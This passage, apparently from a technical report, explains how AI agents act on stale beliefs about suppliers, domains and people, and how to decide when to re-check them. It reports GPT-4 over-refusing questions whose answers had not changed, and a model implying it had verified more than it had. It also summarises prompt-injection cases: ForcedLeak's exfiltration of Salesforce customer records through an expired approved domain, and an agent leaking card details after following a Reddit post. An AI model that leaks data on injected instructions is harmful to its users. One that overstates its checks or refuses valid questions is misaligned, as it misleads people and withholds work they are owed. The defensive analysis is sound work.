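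Some changes would not appear even on a complete list. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where to go on safari next month, when a drought has driven the animals away from a famous reserve. The agent confirms that the reserve is open and recommends it. To avoid this mistake, the agent would have to know about the drought already, which is one reason the researchers also want developers to keep updating the model's own knowledge.

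### Telling the agent to verify everything

As a simpler remedy, Phukan and colleagues suggest adding one sentence to the agent's instructions: "Before finalizing your answer, verify the facts it relies on". They expect this to help because more reasoning helped when it led to searches, but they did not test it.

One objection is that checking assumptions multiplies the agent's work. The agent still has to work out what it has assumed, because the answer does not contain those facts. It then has to check every assumption for every candidate, replace each candidate who fails, and check the replacements too.

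If an agent needs *n* candidates, makes *m* assumptions about each, and finds that a share *p* of candidates pass, it will make about *nm*/*p* checks. For five speakers with three assumptions each, that is 15 checks if everyone passes, about 17 if 90% pass and 30 if half pass. Checking replacements therefore adds little work when most of the agent's beliefs are still true. The number of assumptions matters more, and it can grow quickly. For example, Velmar's client library may depend on dozens of other packages, each with its own publisher.

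More searching can also make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search. Search raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But on questions with no answer, such as who won a future World Cup, the rate at which they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. One model, o4-mini, stopped improving after about seven searches, while the cost of each correct answer kept rising. These are older models, but GPT-5.4 also made a median of 16 searches per request to get its high score on the shared set of death requests. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that models overuse even relevant tools, and proposes judging each call by whether it is necessary, useful and worth its cost.

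A general instruction may also be too easy to overlook. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested agents in simulated worlds where reading a record could prevent the agent from later changing the fact it described. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, often read records they should have left alone. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these errors, and the same reminder on every record prevented most of them. This is only an analogy, because those agents had to avoid reading records rather than notice assumptions, but it suggests that asking "What must be true now?" beside each item in the draft may work better than a single instruction at the top of the prompt.

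For a short task like the Velmar request, an agent could reasonably check all four beliefs. When there are more beliefs, Phukan and colleagues recommend choosing which to check based on how likely each is to be outdated and how much the answer depends on it.

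## Deciding when a fresh check is required

The list of assumptions for the Velmar request gives the age of each belief and the consequences if it is wrong. To choose which beliefs to look up, the agent also needs to know how quickly each kind of fact goes out of date and how much effort a lookup takes. A fresh check means looking up the current state of a fact in a source that could show it has changed.

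### The chance that a belief has expired

Every kind of fact has a change rate, which is how often such facts stop being true per year. Call this rate *r*, and let *t* be the knowledge age in years. If the risk is the same at every moment, we can divide the period into *n* short steps, and the fact has a chance of about *rt*/*n* of ending in each one. The chance that it survives all of them is (1 − *rt*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches e^(−*rt*) as the steps get shorter. The chance *p* that the belief has expired is the remainder:

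*p* = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

When *rt* is small, *p* is almost equal to *rt*. A fact with a change rate of 2% a year has about a 1% chance of expiring within six months. At larger values, *p* rises more slowly than *rt* because a belief can expire only once. With a rate of 0.5 a year, *p* is 39% after one year and 63% after two.

Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, used this formula in a program for a robot foreman that decides which trucks to load first. The program gave each kind of fact its own rate of decay. For example, the probability that a truck is still at the dock might fall by 5% every 15 minutes, which leaves about 81% after an hour. Most earlier planning programs assumed that a fact stayed true until something contradicted it, so they had to predict the contradicting event. Dean and Kanazawa pointed out that this is often impossible. A commuter who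 leaves a newspaper on a train can be fairly sure it will be gone the next day, without knowing who will take it or when.

An agent that remembers a supplier called Velmar can doubt that Velmar still owns its domain without knowing how Velmar might have lost it.

Dean and Kanazawa also explained how to learn the rates. The program periodically checks whether a fact still holds, records how long each example lasted, and fits the curve to those durations. An operator could do the same by counting how often an agent's checks find that a remembered package, address or contact has changed.

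### Published change rates

Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies* counted 411 chief executive changes among more than 3,600 companies in 2025, or 11%. In November 2025, The Conference Board, a business research group, projected a rate of 13% for that year among the large American companies in the S&P 500, up from 10% in 2024.

The change rate for a yearly share *a* is *r* = −ln(1 − *a*), so 11% becomes about 0.117. At that rate, the chief executive an agent remembers has a 10% chance of having left after 11 months and a 22% chance after 26 months. An agent can adjust the rate if it knows more about the company. Korn Ferry found turnover of 15% at state-owned companies and 10% at others, and The Conference Board gives 18% for the worst-performing quarter of companies in the Russell 3000, a broader American index. None of these figures covers account managers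 like Joan Pell, who probably change jobs more often.

Domain renewal rates are widely published, but they don't directly measure how often domains change hands. According to DNIB's *The Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026), the renewal rate in the second quarter of 2026 was 75.2% for .com and .net names, 81.6% for .uk names and 17.5% for .xyz names. The roughly 25% of .com and .net names that weren't renewed can't be used as the yearly chance that a supplier's .com domain will change hands. That share includes names that people registered on speculation or for projects they soon abandoned, and an established company is much less likely to let its main domain lapse. A lapsed name may also have no new owner, while a domain that one company sells to another may never lapse. The rates are more useful for comparing types of domain, and they give an agent more reason to doubt a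 remembered .xyz address than a remembered .uk one.

Researchers tend to track changes in software interfaces by release rather than by year. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) follows 830 functions, methods and classes that maintainers had deprecated, meaning they had told programmers to stop using them. By August 2025, the original code was gone or the old call had stopped working in 753 cases. An agent that remembers a deprecation notice should therefore expect the old call to fail eventually, although the study gives no yearly rate.

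The 17 people interviewed for *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) generally introduced breaking changes (changes that make existing calls fail) to service APIs every three to six months. At that pace, Velmar's API would have had three to seven breaking changes in the 21 months since the agent's information about it was current. Each breaks only some calls, so the agent's call might still work.

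An agent can't rely on version numbers to rule out such changes. Under the usual convention, only a change in the first number, such as from 2.9 to 3.0, signals that existing programs may break. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, concluded that other releases routinely break programs too.

### Where a constant rate fails

Many facts end on a schedule. A mayor with a six-year term is unlikely to leave in any given month of the second year and quite likely to leave just after the next election. A domain registration that runs until March will not normally lapse in January. The formula still works if the agent replaces *rt* with the total risk over the period, but checking the end date is often simpler. If a term, registration or contract was due to end between the effective cutoff and today, the agent should treat the belief as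 doubtful whatever the average rate is.

A model may have learned in training the date when a fact will stop being true. Korn Ferry found that boards named the next chief executive before the old one left in 53% of cases, and those successors had an average of 75 days to prepare. Software maintainers and API providers also often announce a shutdown well in advance. A model whose training data ends between the announcement and the change could know both the present fact and its end date.

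In Dean and Kanazawa's example of a predictable jump in the rate, a loudspeaker announcement that the factory closes in 15 minutes makes a number of truck drivers leave at once. They also noted that some drivers are more patient than others, so one rate for all drivers can be misleading. A single rate can also be misleading for domains. Suppose that half of a group of domains have a 50% chance of lapsing each year and the other half never lapse. A quarter of the group lapses in the first year. If that rate stayed constant, 44% would have lapsed after two years, but the actual figure is 37.5%, because domains that never lapse make up a larger share of those left after the first year.

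Average rates of change can also shift over time. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index* recorded an eight-year high in CEO departures in 2025, but *Trotz wachsender globaler Unsicherheit* (2026), a German press release, reported the fewest announced departures in any first half-year since 2018. *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs* (2018) describes a study of 317 Java libraries in which breaking changes became more frequent over time.

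The formula fails most seriously against attackers, because they choose names that people trust, as the buyer of the WordPress plugins did. The owner of a reputable domain is less likely to let it lapse by accident, but the name is worth more to a criminal. An average over all names will therefore understate the danger for the best-known ones. Counts of past takeovers will also be too low, because a hostile new controller tries to hide the change.

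It helps to estimate the chances of ordinary and hostile changes separately. Velmar might be fairly likely to move to a new domain and very unlikely to lose its old one to a thief, but the theft would do far more harm.

### Predicting how long a fact will last

A table of average rates can't cover every fact an agent might use. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced the task of predicting how long a particular fact will stay true. Zhang and Choi trained BERT, an early language model, to read a statement and fill in how long it would stay true. Their training examples came from dated facts in Wikidata and from news reports that mentioned a duration, such as a goalkeeper's new 12-month contract. One version assigned a probability to each of 13 durations, ranging from seconds to centuries, and another gave a single number.

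On facts drawn from real search queries, the model predicted 65% of durations to within three years, compared with 11% for always guessing the average duration. Some of the remaining predictions were very wrong, so the average error was still more than eight years.

Zhang and Choi then used the predictions to correct overconfident answers. They tested two question-answering models, trained on answers from 2018, on 322 questions as of 2021, by which time 157 of the answers had changed. They multiplied each model's confidence in an answer by the predicted chance that the fact would last longer than three years. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.265 to 0.131 for one model and from 0.433 to 0.235 for the other.

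Much of this improvement came from lowering confidence in general. Reducing confidence by the same amount for every question lowered the gaps to 0.180 and 0.259. Accounting for which facts change quickly clearly helped the first model but added little for the second.

Another experiment used the predictions to decide when to search. The system looked up an answer in a newer copy of Wikipedia only if the predicted chance that the fact had changed was at least 50%. It searched for 45.7% of the questions and answered 20.5% correctly, compared with 19.6% for a system that always searched and 17.4% for one that never did. The lead over always searching was only about three questions and may be due to chance, but the system made fewer than half as many searches.

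GPT-4, tested for comparison, was far too cautious. It declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

The method ignores when a fact began. This makes no difference if facts change at a constant rate, but it is a weakness for fixed terms, since a mayor five years into a six-year term is much closer to leaving than one who has just taken office.

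A 50% threshold also treats every mistake as equally serious. If a domain has a 0.1% chance of hostile takeover each year, it would take almost 700 years for the cumulative chance to reach 50% and trigger a check. An agent about to send confidential files needs a rule that accounts for the possible loss.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *L* be the loss from acting on an expired belief. An agent that acts without checking has an expected loss of *pL*. If it checks first, it pays the cost of the check, *c*, and still suffers the loss when the check misses the change. If *d* is the share of expired beliefs that the check would catch, the expected cost becomes *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is the cheaper choice when:

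*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a supplier's domain has a 0.1% yearly chance of hostile takeover, the agent's knowledge is 18 months old, and sending drawings to a stranger would cost $50,000. The chance that the domain has been taken over in that time is about 0.15%. A check that catches 80% of takeovers is worth 0.0015 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $60, far more than the ten cents a lookup might cost.

These numbers are only illustrative, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. The ten-cent lookup is worthwhile unless the yearly chance of a takeover is below about one in 600,000. Uncertainty about the rate is also a reason to check. If the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, the average is 0.37%, and the check is worth about $222.

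Suppose a user wants questions for an office quiz, and one asks who runs a certain large company. After 11 months, the agent's remembered answer has a 10% chance of being out of date, almost 70 times the chance for the belief about the domain. But a wrong answer in a quiz does little harm. If the loss is 50 cents and a search would catch 95% of changes, the check is worth about five cents, and the agent can reasonably skip it.

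The value of *d* depends on where the agent looks. If a supplier has been taken over by a hostile party, *d* is close to zero for a check of its home page, because the new controller can copy the old page. That check is worth almost nothing, however large the possible loss. An independent source, meaning one that the present controller can't alter, is much more likely to reveal the change.

The cost *c* includes false alarms as well as the price of the lookup. If a check wrongly flags 1% of good domains and each false alarm causes $500 of delay, false alarms add about $5 per check, and the $60 check is still worthwhile. At 15%, they add about $75, and the agent would do better with a more accurate check or no check at all.

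The next table applies the rule to the Velmar request. The ages come from the earlier estimates, and all the other inputs are invented.

| Belief | Change rate per year | Age | Chance expired | Loss if wrong | Share caught | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stranger controls Velmar's domain | 0.1% | 21 months | 0.17% | $50,000 | 80% | $70 |
| No outsider can publish the client library | 0.1% | 21 months | 0.17% | $100,000 | 50% | $87 |
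| The API accepts the remembered calls | 50% | 21 months | 58% | $5 | 90% | $2.60 |
| Velmar still makes this kind of part | 5% | 21 months | 8% | $100 | 90% | $7.50 |
| Joan Pell still handles the account | 15% | 26 months | 28% | $40 | 70% | $7.80 |

All five checks are worth far more than ten cents. If the agent could make only two, it should check the two beliefs least likely to be wrong. The API call is the most likely to fail, but a failed call usually produces an error message, and the agent can try again.

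The rule applies to each belief separately, but one check can cover several. For example, confirming who owns the domain protects both the message to Pell and the drawings. The agent should therefore add up the values of everything a single lookup would settle. It can also delay a check until it is sure it will need the belief. It doesn't need to confirm Pell's address, for instance, if Velmar no longer makes the part.

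### How well models judge elapsed time

An operator could write this calculation into the software around the model or leave it to the model's own judgement. In October 2025, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues) tested that judgement. Its dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules, which rarely change, to stock-market orders, which change within seconds. In each of the 1,864 conversations, an agent has already used a tool, and the user then asks a question that the agent could answer from the earlier result or by calling the tool again.

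The researchers made three versions of every conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. The long gap averaged three months for baggage rules and three hours for stock orders. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again in each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where the judgements clearly favoured one answer.

The researchers scored each model by averaging how often it called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not. Random guessing would score 50%. None of the 18 models scored much above 55% without timestamps on the messages, and none scored above 65% with them. The researchers had removed cases on which people disagreed, so the models were failing on fairly clear ones.

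Timestamps made most models call the tool more often, whether or not people thought a call was necessary. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when about the same amount of time had passed, which suggests that they were roughly estimating elapsed time from the number of messages. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts mentioned a timestamp. Stating the elapsed time directly, for example "2 minutes passed", raised scores by at most four points.

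Reminding models that the environment might change and that they should watch the time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples helped o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most of the other models. Further training worked much better. The researchers trained five small open models on people's preferences in 50 of the scenarios, and all five improved greatly on the other 26.

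TicToc measures agreement with people's preferences, so it doesn't show how often the old information was wrong. Those people judged only whether to call the tool, without weighing the consequences of a mistake. The outdated information was also in the conversation, where the model could see when it had arrived, whereas a belief from training has no timestamp, which probably makes the decision harder. Newer models may do better, but for now it seems safer to tell an agent explicitly how quickly information changes, with examples, than to give it a general instruction to consider how much time has passed.

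### Fixed rules for high-stakes actions

Some actions may be serious enough that the agent should always check first, whatever the formula gives. Obvious candidates are making payments, sending passwords or other credentials, running downloaded code and making claims about living people.

One argument for fixed rules is that nobody knows the rate of hostile takeovers well, so a model could underestimate it and skip a necessary check. An attacker could encourage this mistake with a reassuring message. Software outside the model can enforce a rule such as "no payment to an account that nobody has confirmed this month", and the model can't override it. Rules are also easy to audit. For large payments, the calculation will nearly always favour checking, so the agent loses little by skipping it.

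An agent that considers only the potential harm to the user will check claims about living people too rarely, because a mistake may instead harm the person described. Suppose an agent writes in a background report that a businesswoman is awaiting trial for fraud, but the court has since acquitted her. She could lose a contract because of the error, even if it barely affects the user.

The main objection to requiring a fresh check for fixed categories of action is that the checks would be too frequent. A programming agent may run code hundreds of times an hour, and a company may pay the same supplier every day. If each action prompts a question to a person, that person will soon start approving requests without reading them. Fixed categories also miss some of the worst cases. Sending Velmar's drawings involves no payment, credentials, downloaded code or claims about a person, yet it could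 cost $50,000. Meanwhile, a rule for all payments would apply to a two-dollar parking fee. An agent can also satisfy a rule with a worthless check, such as looking at the home page of a stolen domain.

The best compromise is probably to keep a short list of mandatory checks and use the formula for everything else. The list should describe consequences as well as actions, so that it includes sending any confidential file to an outside address. Each rule should specify what counts as an adequate source, and a recent check should satisfy the rule for a limited time. The programming agent would then check a package when first installing it, but not each time it runs the code.

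AI developers' written rules for their models combine fixed instructions with appeals to judgement. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude models may trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, which is close to weighing the chance of an error against its consequences. System prompts that Anthropic has published for its Claude apps are more specific and include an instruction to search before answering questions about deaths, elections or who currently holds a position.

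The constitution's advice is sensible for most tools, but a tool can be "well-established" because of its past record and no longer be safe. The JavaScript library axios was well established when attackers hijacked it. The search instruction would help with a direct question about a death, but the BlindToChange results suggest it may not be enough for an indirect request, such as the one for a foreword.

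### When no check is possible

Sometimes the agent has no internet access, the only available source belongs to the entity being checked, or the search finds nothing recent. The agent then has to compare the expected loss from acting, *pL*, with the cost of waiting. For the Velmar drawings, the expected loss is about $87. Waiting is probably cheaper if the quotation can wait until the engineer has phoned Velmar, but it may not be if a production line has stopped.

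Asking the user is often the best choice, since the engineer may have spoken to Joan Pell last week. The agent should ask about a specific belief and say how old it is, as in "My information that Joan Pell handles your account dates from about October 2024. Is she still the right person?" A vague question such as "Shall I proceed?" may get a yes from a user who doesn't know what is in doubt. The user's information can be out of date too, so it helps to ask when they last dealt with Pell.

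If nobody is available, the agent can limit itself to steps that it or the user can undo. It could save the message to Pell as a draft, prepare the drawings without sending them, and write the code that calls the API and test it against a simulated version. Installing the client library is riskier, because a malicious package can copy files or passwords as soon as it runs, and removing the package later doesn't undo that. Installing it in an isolated environment with no network access and no confidential files would avoid most of that risk.

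When the user only wants information and the agent doesn't need to act on it, a dated caveat may be enough. For example, "Velmar made this type of part as of March 2025, and I could not confirm that it still does" identifies the uncertain fact and how old the information is. A general warning that some information may be outdated does neither. The agent must also not imply that it has confirmed more than it has, a mistake DeepSeek-V4-Pro made when it recommended Ed Iskenderian.

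Adding a caveat doesn't make an irreversible action safer. If the agent can't confirm who controls Velmar's domain, can't reach the engineer and has no harmless way to proceed, it should stop before sending the drawings. It should then report what it has finished, which belief it couldn't confirm, and what would settle the question, such as calling a phone number on an old invoice.

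## Checking domains, organizations and people

Before sending the drawings, the agent needs to know who controls Velmar's domain today and whether that is still the company it remembers. It can learn little about either from the quickest checks, such as loading the home page.

### How a domain gets a new owner

A customer registers a domain, usually for one to ten years, through a registrar, a company that sells domain names. The registrar enters the name in the database of the registry, the organization that runs an ending such as .com. ICANN, a non-profit, sets the rules for generic endings such as .com and .org, while countries set their own for endings such as .uk.

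Under ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, the registrar must remind the owner about a month before the registration expires and again about a week before. If the owner doesn't renew, the registrar must send another reminder within five days after expiry. The registrar may delete the registration at any time after it expires, but *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes a common grace period of 30 to 45 days. After deletion, the former owner has another 30 days to restore the name, and the name doesn't work during that time. Five days later, anyone can register it. On this timetable, a name becomes available 65 to 80 days after it expires. Some buyers use software that registers a name less than a second after its release.

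The owner may miss the last reminder if their contact address uses the expired domain, because the registrar may have cut off that address before sending it. ICANN recommends giving a second address on another domain.

A domain can also change owners without being deleted. The owner can sell it, or the registration agreement may let the registrar transfer an expired name to somebody else. A deleted name is offline for at least 30 days, so a program that calls it every day would detect the outage, but a sale can happen without interrupting the service.

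### What the usual checks prove

| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The page loads and looks right | Someone runs a website there | Who runs it, since anyone can copy the old page |
| The certificate is valid | Its holder controlled the domain when the issuer last checked | Whether the holder is the company the model remembers |
| The creation date is old | Nobody has deleted and re-registered the name since then | Sales, and transfers that kept the registration |
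| Certificate logs have no gaps | The domain had certificates throughout | Who asked for them |
| An independent source links to the domain | The company used it when someone last updated that source | Everything since |

A TLS certificate ties a domain name to a cryptographic key, so a browser or agent can confirm it has reached a server entitled to use the name. Before issuing one, the issuer makes the applicant prove control of the domain, for instance by placing a particular file on the website. A stranger who has just bought Velmar's lapsed domain can pass that test as easily as Velmar could.

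The proof that a certificate holder controls a domain may also be old. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a decision by certificate issuers and browser makers, calls certificates "representations of a point in time state of reality" and gradually reduces how long they can remain valid. According to *The 200-Day Certificate Deadline Is Coming*, a certificate issued since 15 March 2026 can last at most 200 days, and the issuer can rely on a check of domain control that is up to 200 days old. A certificate that is still valid may therefore depend on a check made about 400 days ago.

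Certificates issued before that date can last longer, and Stanford University IT notes that they still work. Under the earlier limits, a certificate could last 398 days and rely on a check up to 398 days old when it was issued. In early December 2026, an agent could therefore encounter a valid certificate that relies on a check from February 2025, almost 22 months earlier. By March 2029, the limits will fall to 47 days for the certificate and 10 days for the check.

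Former owners can hold working certificates for domains they have given up. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) found in *Stale TLS Certificates* that outsiders holding valid certificates affected more than 15,000 new domains a day. Many of these cases involved a change of hosting company. One of the researchers wrote for the Internet Society that changes of owner affected about 1,200 registered domains a day between 2013 and 2021. Help Net Security's *Zombie linkages are keeping expired domains trusted for years* reports a later count of 7,300 certificates that servers kept using after someone else had registered the domain. The old owner could impersonate the new one, who would be the main victim.

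Some certificates also name the organization that holds them. The issuer of such a certificate has checked the organization's identity, but it can reuse that check for up to 398 days. A certificate that names Velmar is better evidence than one that gives only the domain, but it doesn't show whether somebody has bought Velmar.

Issuers record nearly all new certificates in public logs, where an agent can look up a domain's history. A long gap followed by certificates from a different issuer suggests that the domain lapsed, but doesn't prove it, because companies also switch issuers when they change hosting. The absence of a gap proves even less for now, because a 200-day certificate can outlast an entire lapse of 65 to 80 days, so the logs may look continuous even though the domain has a new owner.

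### Registration records

A domain's registration record is the best place to check whether the registration has lapsed. RDAP, a lookup system that replaced WHOIS, has been the definitive source of these records for generic domains since 28 January 2025 (ICANN, 2025).

ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026) requires a domain's registration record to include the registrar and the creation date, defined as when the registry created the entry. Deleting and re-registering a domain therefore resets the date. If the model remembers Velmar using the domain in March 2025 and the record gives a creation date of June 2026, the name lapsed and someone registered it again. Velmar may have let it lapse by mistake and re-registered it, but the agent should assume the new registrant is a stranger until it has better evidence.

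An old creation date is weaker evidence, because a domain can be sold without the date being reset. The record may not identify the owner either, because registrars can hide a registrant's name, street and telephone number. They may also hide the company's name unless the registrant agrees to publish it.

The record also has an "updated" date, which changes whenever any of many entries is edited, including the registrant's name. If that date is earlier than the model's effective cutoff for the company, the registration has probably not changed hands since the cutoff. Few records will pass this test, because routine edits such as new name servers also change the date. Someone who buys the whole company may also leave the record unchanged.

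The lookup tool can itself rely on an outdated address. In 2024, researchers at the security firm watchTowr paid $20 for a lapsed domain that had hosted the WHOIS server for .mobi names. Within days, more than 135,000 systems had sent it about 2.5 million queries, SC Media reported. An attacker who bought the domain could have obtained fraudulent certificates. An agent's lookup software should find the right server through RDAP's directory instead of using an address that a programmer entered years ago.

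### How often re-registered domains turn hostile

Muzammil and colleagues built a system called EchoLoc to find re-registered domains and judge what their new owners do with them. It works in four steps:

1. EchoLoc reads a feed of new registrations and searches past records for an earlier registration of the same name.
2. It keeps the names that customers of Infoblox, a network security company, still look up, and sets aside those already in Infoblox's threat data.
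3. It downloads each website, groups near-identical pages, and has GPT-4o rate how dangerous the remaining ones look.
4. A separate classifier combines those ratings with features of the page's code and appearance, and labels the site malicious or benign. The researchers trained it on 2,000 sites that a security professional had labelled.

In tests, the classifier was 98.1% accurate. It detected 95% of the malicious sites, and 95% of the sites it flagged were malicious.

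The researchers ran EchoLoc for 32 days in July and August 2025. Of 144.6 million new registrations, about 1.5 million were re-registrations, and Infoblox's customers looked up 66,000 of those. Counting both EchoLoc's verdicts and Infoblox's existing data, 9,171 of the 66,000 (13.9%) were malicious.

Of the 3,841 malicious sites that EchoLoc newly identified, 3,039 were gambling sites and 308 were scams. One domain had hosted a golf club's website since 1998 and now promotes a slot-machine app. Another, netdna-ssl.com, used to deliver style sheets and code to other companies' websites. It expired in July 2025 and now redirects to a service for unauthorized downloads, but programs have kept requesting files from thousands of addresses under it. An agent that calls a remembered API has the same problem as those programs, because nobody looks at the page and notices the change.

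EchoLoc covers only Infoblox's customers, and it can't confirm that the owner changed because the records usually hide names. It also judges a domain mainly by its web page, so it might well label the site benign if someone who wanted Velmar's drawings left the page blank or copied the old one. If Velmar's domain has lapsed and someone has re-registered it, 13.9% is a rough starting estimate of the chance that the new owner is malicious. But the drawings shouldn't go to a harmless stranger either, so for this task the agent only needs to know whether the domain is still Velmar's.

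### Addresses that models invent

A wrong address in a model's answer may never have belonged to the company. For *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025), the security firm Netcraft asked GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands' websites. The models gave 131 hostnames (full addresses such as login.example.com) on 97 domains. Of those domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to other businesses. The brands therefore did not control 33 of the 97 domains (34%), although Netcraft's headline gives this as 34% of the hostnames.

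Netcraft doesn't report how many of the 28 unused domains once belonged to the brands, so some may be lapsed addresses rather than ones the models made up. The models did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global companies. They would probably do badly on a small supplier like Velmar too.

*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, focuses on web addresses that models invent. Unit 42 sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different addresses. About 37% of them led nowhere. Of those, half were invented pages on real domains, another 40% had an invented subdomain (the part in front of a real domain), and only 10.8%, or about 87,630, had a wholly invented domain. Unit 42 also counts roughly 250,000 unregistered domains that an attacker could buy, which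 is hard to reconcile with that smaller number.

The prompts deliberately exploited known weaknesses of language models, so the percentages are higher than they would be in ordinary use. The cases that followed are better evidence of danger. On 8 March 2026 both models invented the same address for a postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered the domain on 31 March and used it for a fake shop that collected payment details. In another case, someone registered a domain 51 days after the models invented it, and the new site used the postal service's exact brand colour.

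Old invoices, archived web pages and earlier registration records can help to tell a lapsed domain from an invented one, because they may show that Velmar once used the lapsed domain. In either case, the agent should get the current address from an independent source instead of trying variations of the one it remembers.

### The expired domain on Salesforce's approved list

Many organizations limit an agent to a list of approved domains. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building business agents, had such a list in 2025. Noma Security found that text from outsiders could mislead an Agentforce agent into sending out customer records, a flaw it named ForcedLeak. The list should have restricted where the agent could send them.

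SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that my-salesforce-cms.com, a trusted Salesforce domain, had been allowed to expire. Researchers bought it for $5, according to BeyondMachines. Salesforce's software still treated the domain as the company's own, so data could pass to the new owners.

ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* reports that Salesforce learned of the problem on 28 July 2025 and introduced stronger controls on 8 September, and that the case became public on 25 September. Salesforce recovered the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, began to block agents from sending output to any address not on a trusted list. This limits the damage a misled agent can do, but someone still has to keep the list up to date.

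An approved list can go out of date just as a model's memory can, but it is easier to fix. Its operator can store each domain's creation and expiry dates, compare them with the registration record every day, and suspend an entry when the creation date changes or the registration expires. This check would have flagged the Salesforce domain. It would not detect the sale of a domain, so someone should also confirm periodically that each domain still has the same owner and that the company still needs it.

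### Links found on trusted websites

A large, well-known website is not an independent source if anyone can post on it.

In February 2025, Li, Zhou and colleagues tested an early version of Anthropic's computer-using agent (*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*). They created a website for a product that didn't exist and gave the agent private details to protect, such as a credit card number. The agent gave up the details in all 10 trials when it reached the website through a Reddit post, but in none when the researchers gave it the address directly.

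The researchers conclude that the agent trusted the link because of the platform. That is plausible, but the post also contained instructions to continue on the other website, and those may account for some of the difference. All ten trials used the same post, and current agents may be more careful.

A search engine can also return a fake page hosted on a trusted platform. When Netcraft asked Perplexity, an AI search service, for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo, the first result was a fake page hosted on Google Sites. The domain belonged to Google, and its certificate and registration record would have passed every check above. But anyone can publish a page there, so the agent has to check who controls the page as well as the domain.

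Models can't make up for this by reading the address closely. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 mostly older models malicious addresses with reassuring words added, and the models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of them. The researchers had raised these rates by reworking the wording that failed most often.

Better sources for a company's address include a public register, a regulator's list of licensed firms, a signed contract and the customer's own record of its suppliers. Any of these can be out of date if it hasn't been updated recently. A trade association may link to a member's domain for years after the member lost it, so the agent should check when someone last confirmed the link.

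### Identity, ownership and conduct

A domain check can show that Velmar still controls its domain but may not reveal who controls the organization. When checking an organization, the agent may need to find out which legal entity it is dealing with, who owns that entity, and how the entity now behaves.

Company registers are the best source for a company's identity. In Britain, Companies House gives every company a number that stays the same when the company changes its name, so checking the number on an old invoice against the register is more reliable than comparing names. This check also reveals when a new company has taken the name of a dissolved one.

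Company registers vary in what they reveal about ownership. Companies House lists anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, and companies generally have 14 days to report a change. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, doesn't publish owners. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must report a change of control, or the completion of a major purchase, to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days. The only public evidence of a small private sale may be an announcement, which is better evidence if both buyer and seller have published it on their own websites.

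No register records all of a company's conduct, so the agent has to read the current terms of service and privacy policy and, for serious matters, look for regulators' decisions and court judgments. The terms describe only what the company promises, and a breach may not become public for years.

SpaceX's purchase of the AI coding tool Cursor raises all three questions. The training data of a model with a January 2026 cutoff would describe Cursor as the product of a separate company, Anysphere. SpaceX has since bought it and, by early December 2026, had renamed it Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (2026). Suppose a user now asks an agent to set up Cursor for a team that works on confidential code.

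- **Identity:** The agent must establish that Grok Build is the tool the user means. An announcement on SpaceX's own website would be good evidence, especially if Cursor's old address also redirects there. A message or an advertisement that merely mentions the new name would not be enough, since criminals also send false notices of a change.
- **Ownership:** SpaceX's announcement of the purchase, or a filing if the law requires one, would show who controls the tool.
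- **Conduct:** Neither the purchase nor the new name shows how SpaceX treats customers' code. The agent has to compare the current terms with those the team agreed to, including where the tool sends code and who may use it for training.

An agent that checks only identity would correctly find the renamed product and install it. But the user might object to the new owner or terms, so the agent should tell them about both before giving the tool access to the code.

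### Checking a person

When checking a person, the agent may need to know whether they are alive, whether they still hold their role, whether that role gives them the necessary authority, and whether their account is still theirs. It can rarely confirm all four from a single source.

The employer or institution is the best source for checking who holds a role. A government website will usually name the current minister, and a company register will name the directors, but neither will list an account manager. Staff pages can be years out of date, and people often leave an old job on their professional profiles. Asking someone else at the company is more reliable than either.

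An agent should check a person's authority separately because a job title doesn't show what its holder may approve. Joan Pell might handle the account but lack the power to promise confidentiality or accept a change to the contract. If the engineer needs such a promise, it should come in writing from someone whose authority Velmar has confirmed.

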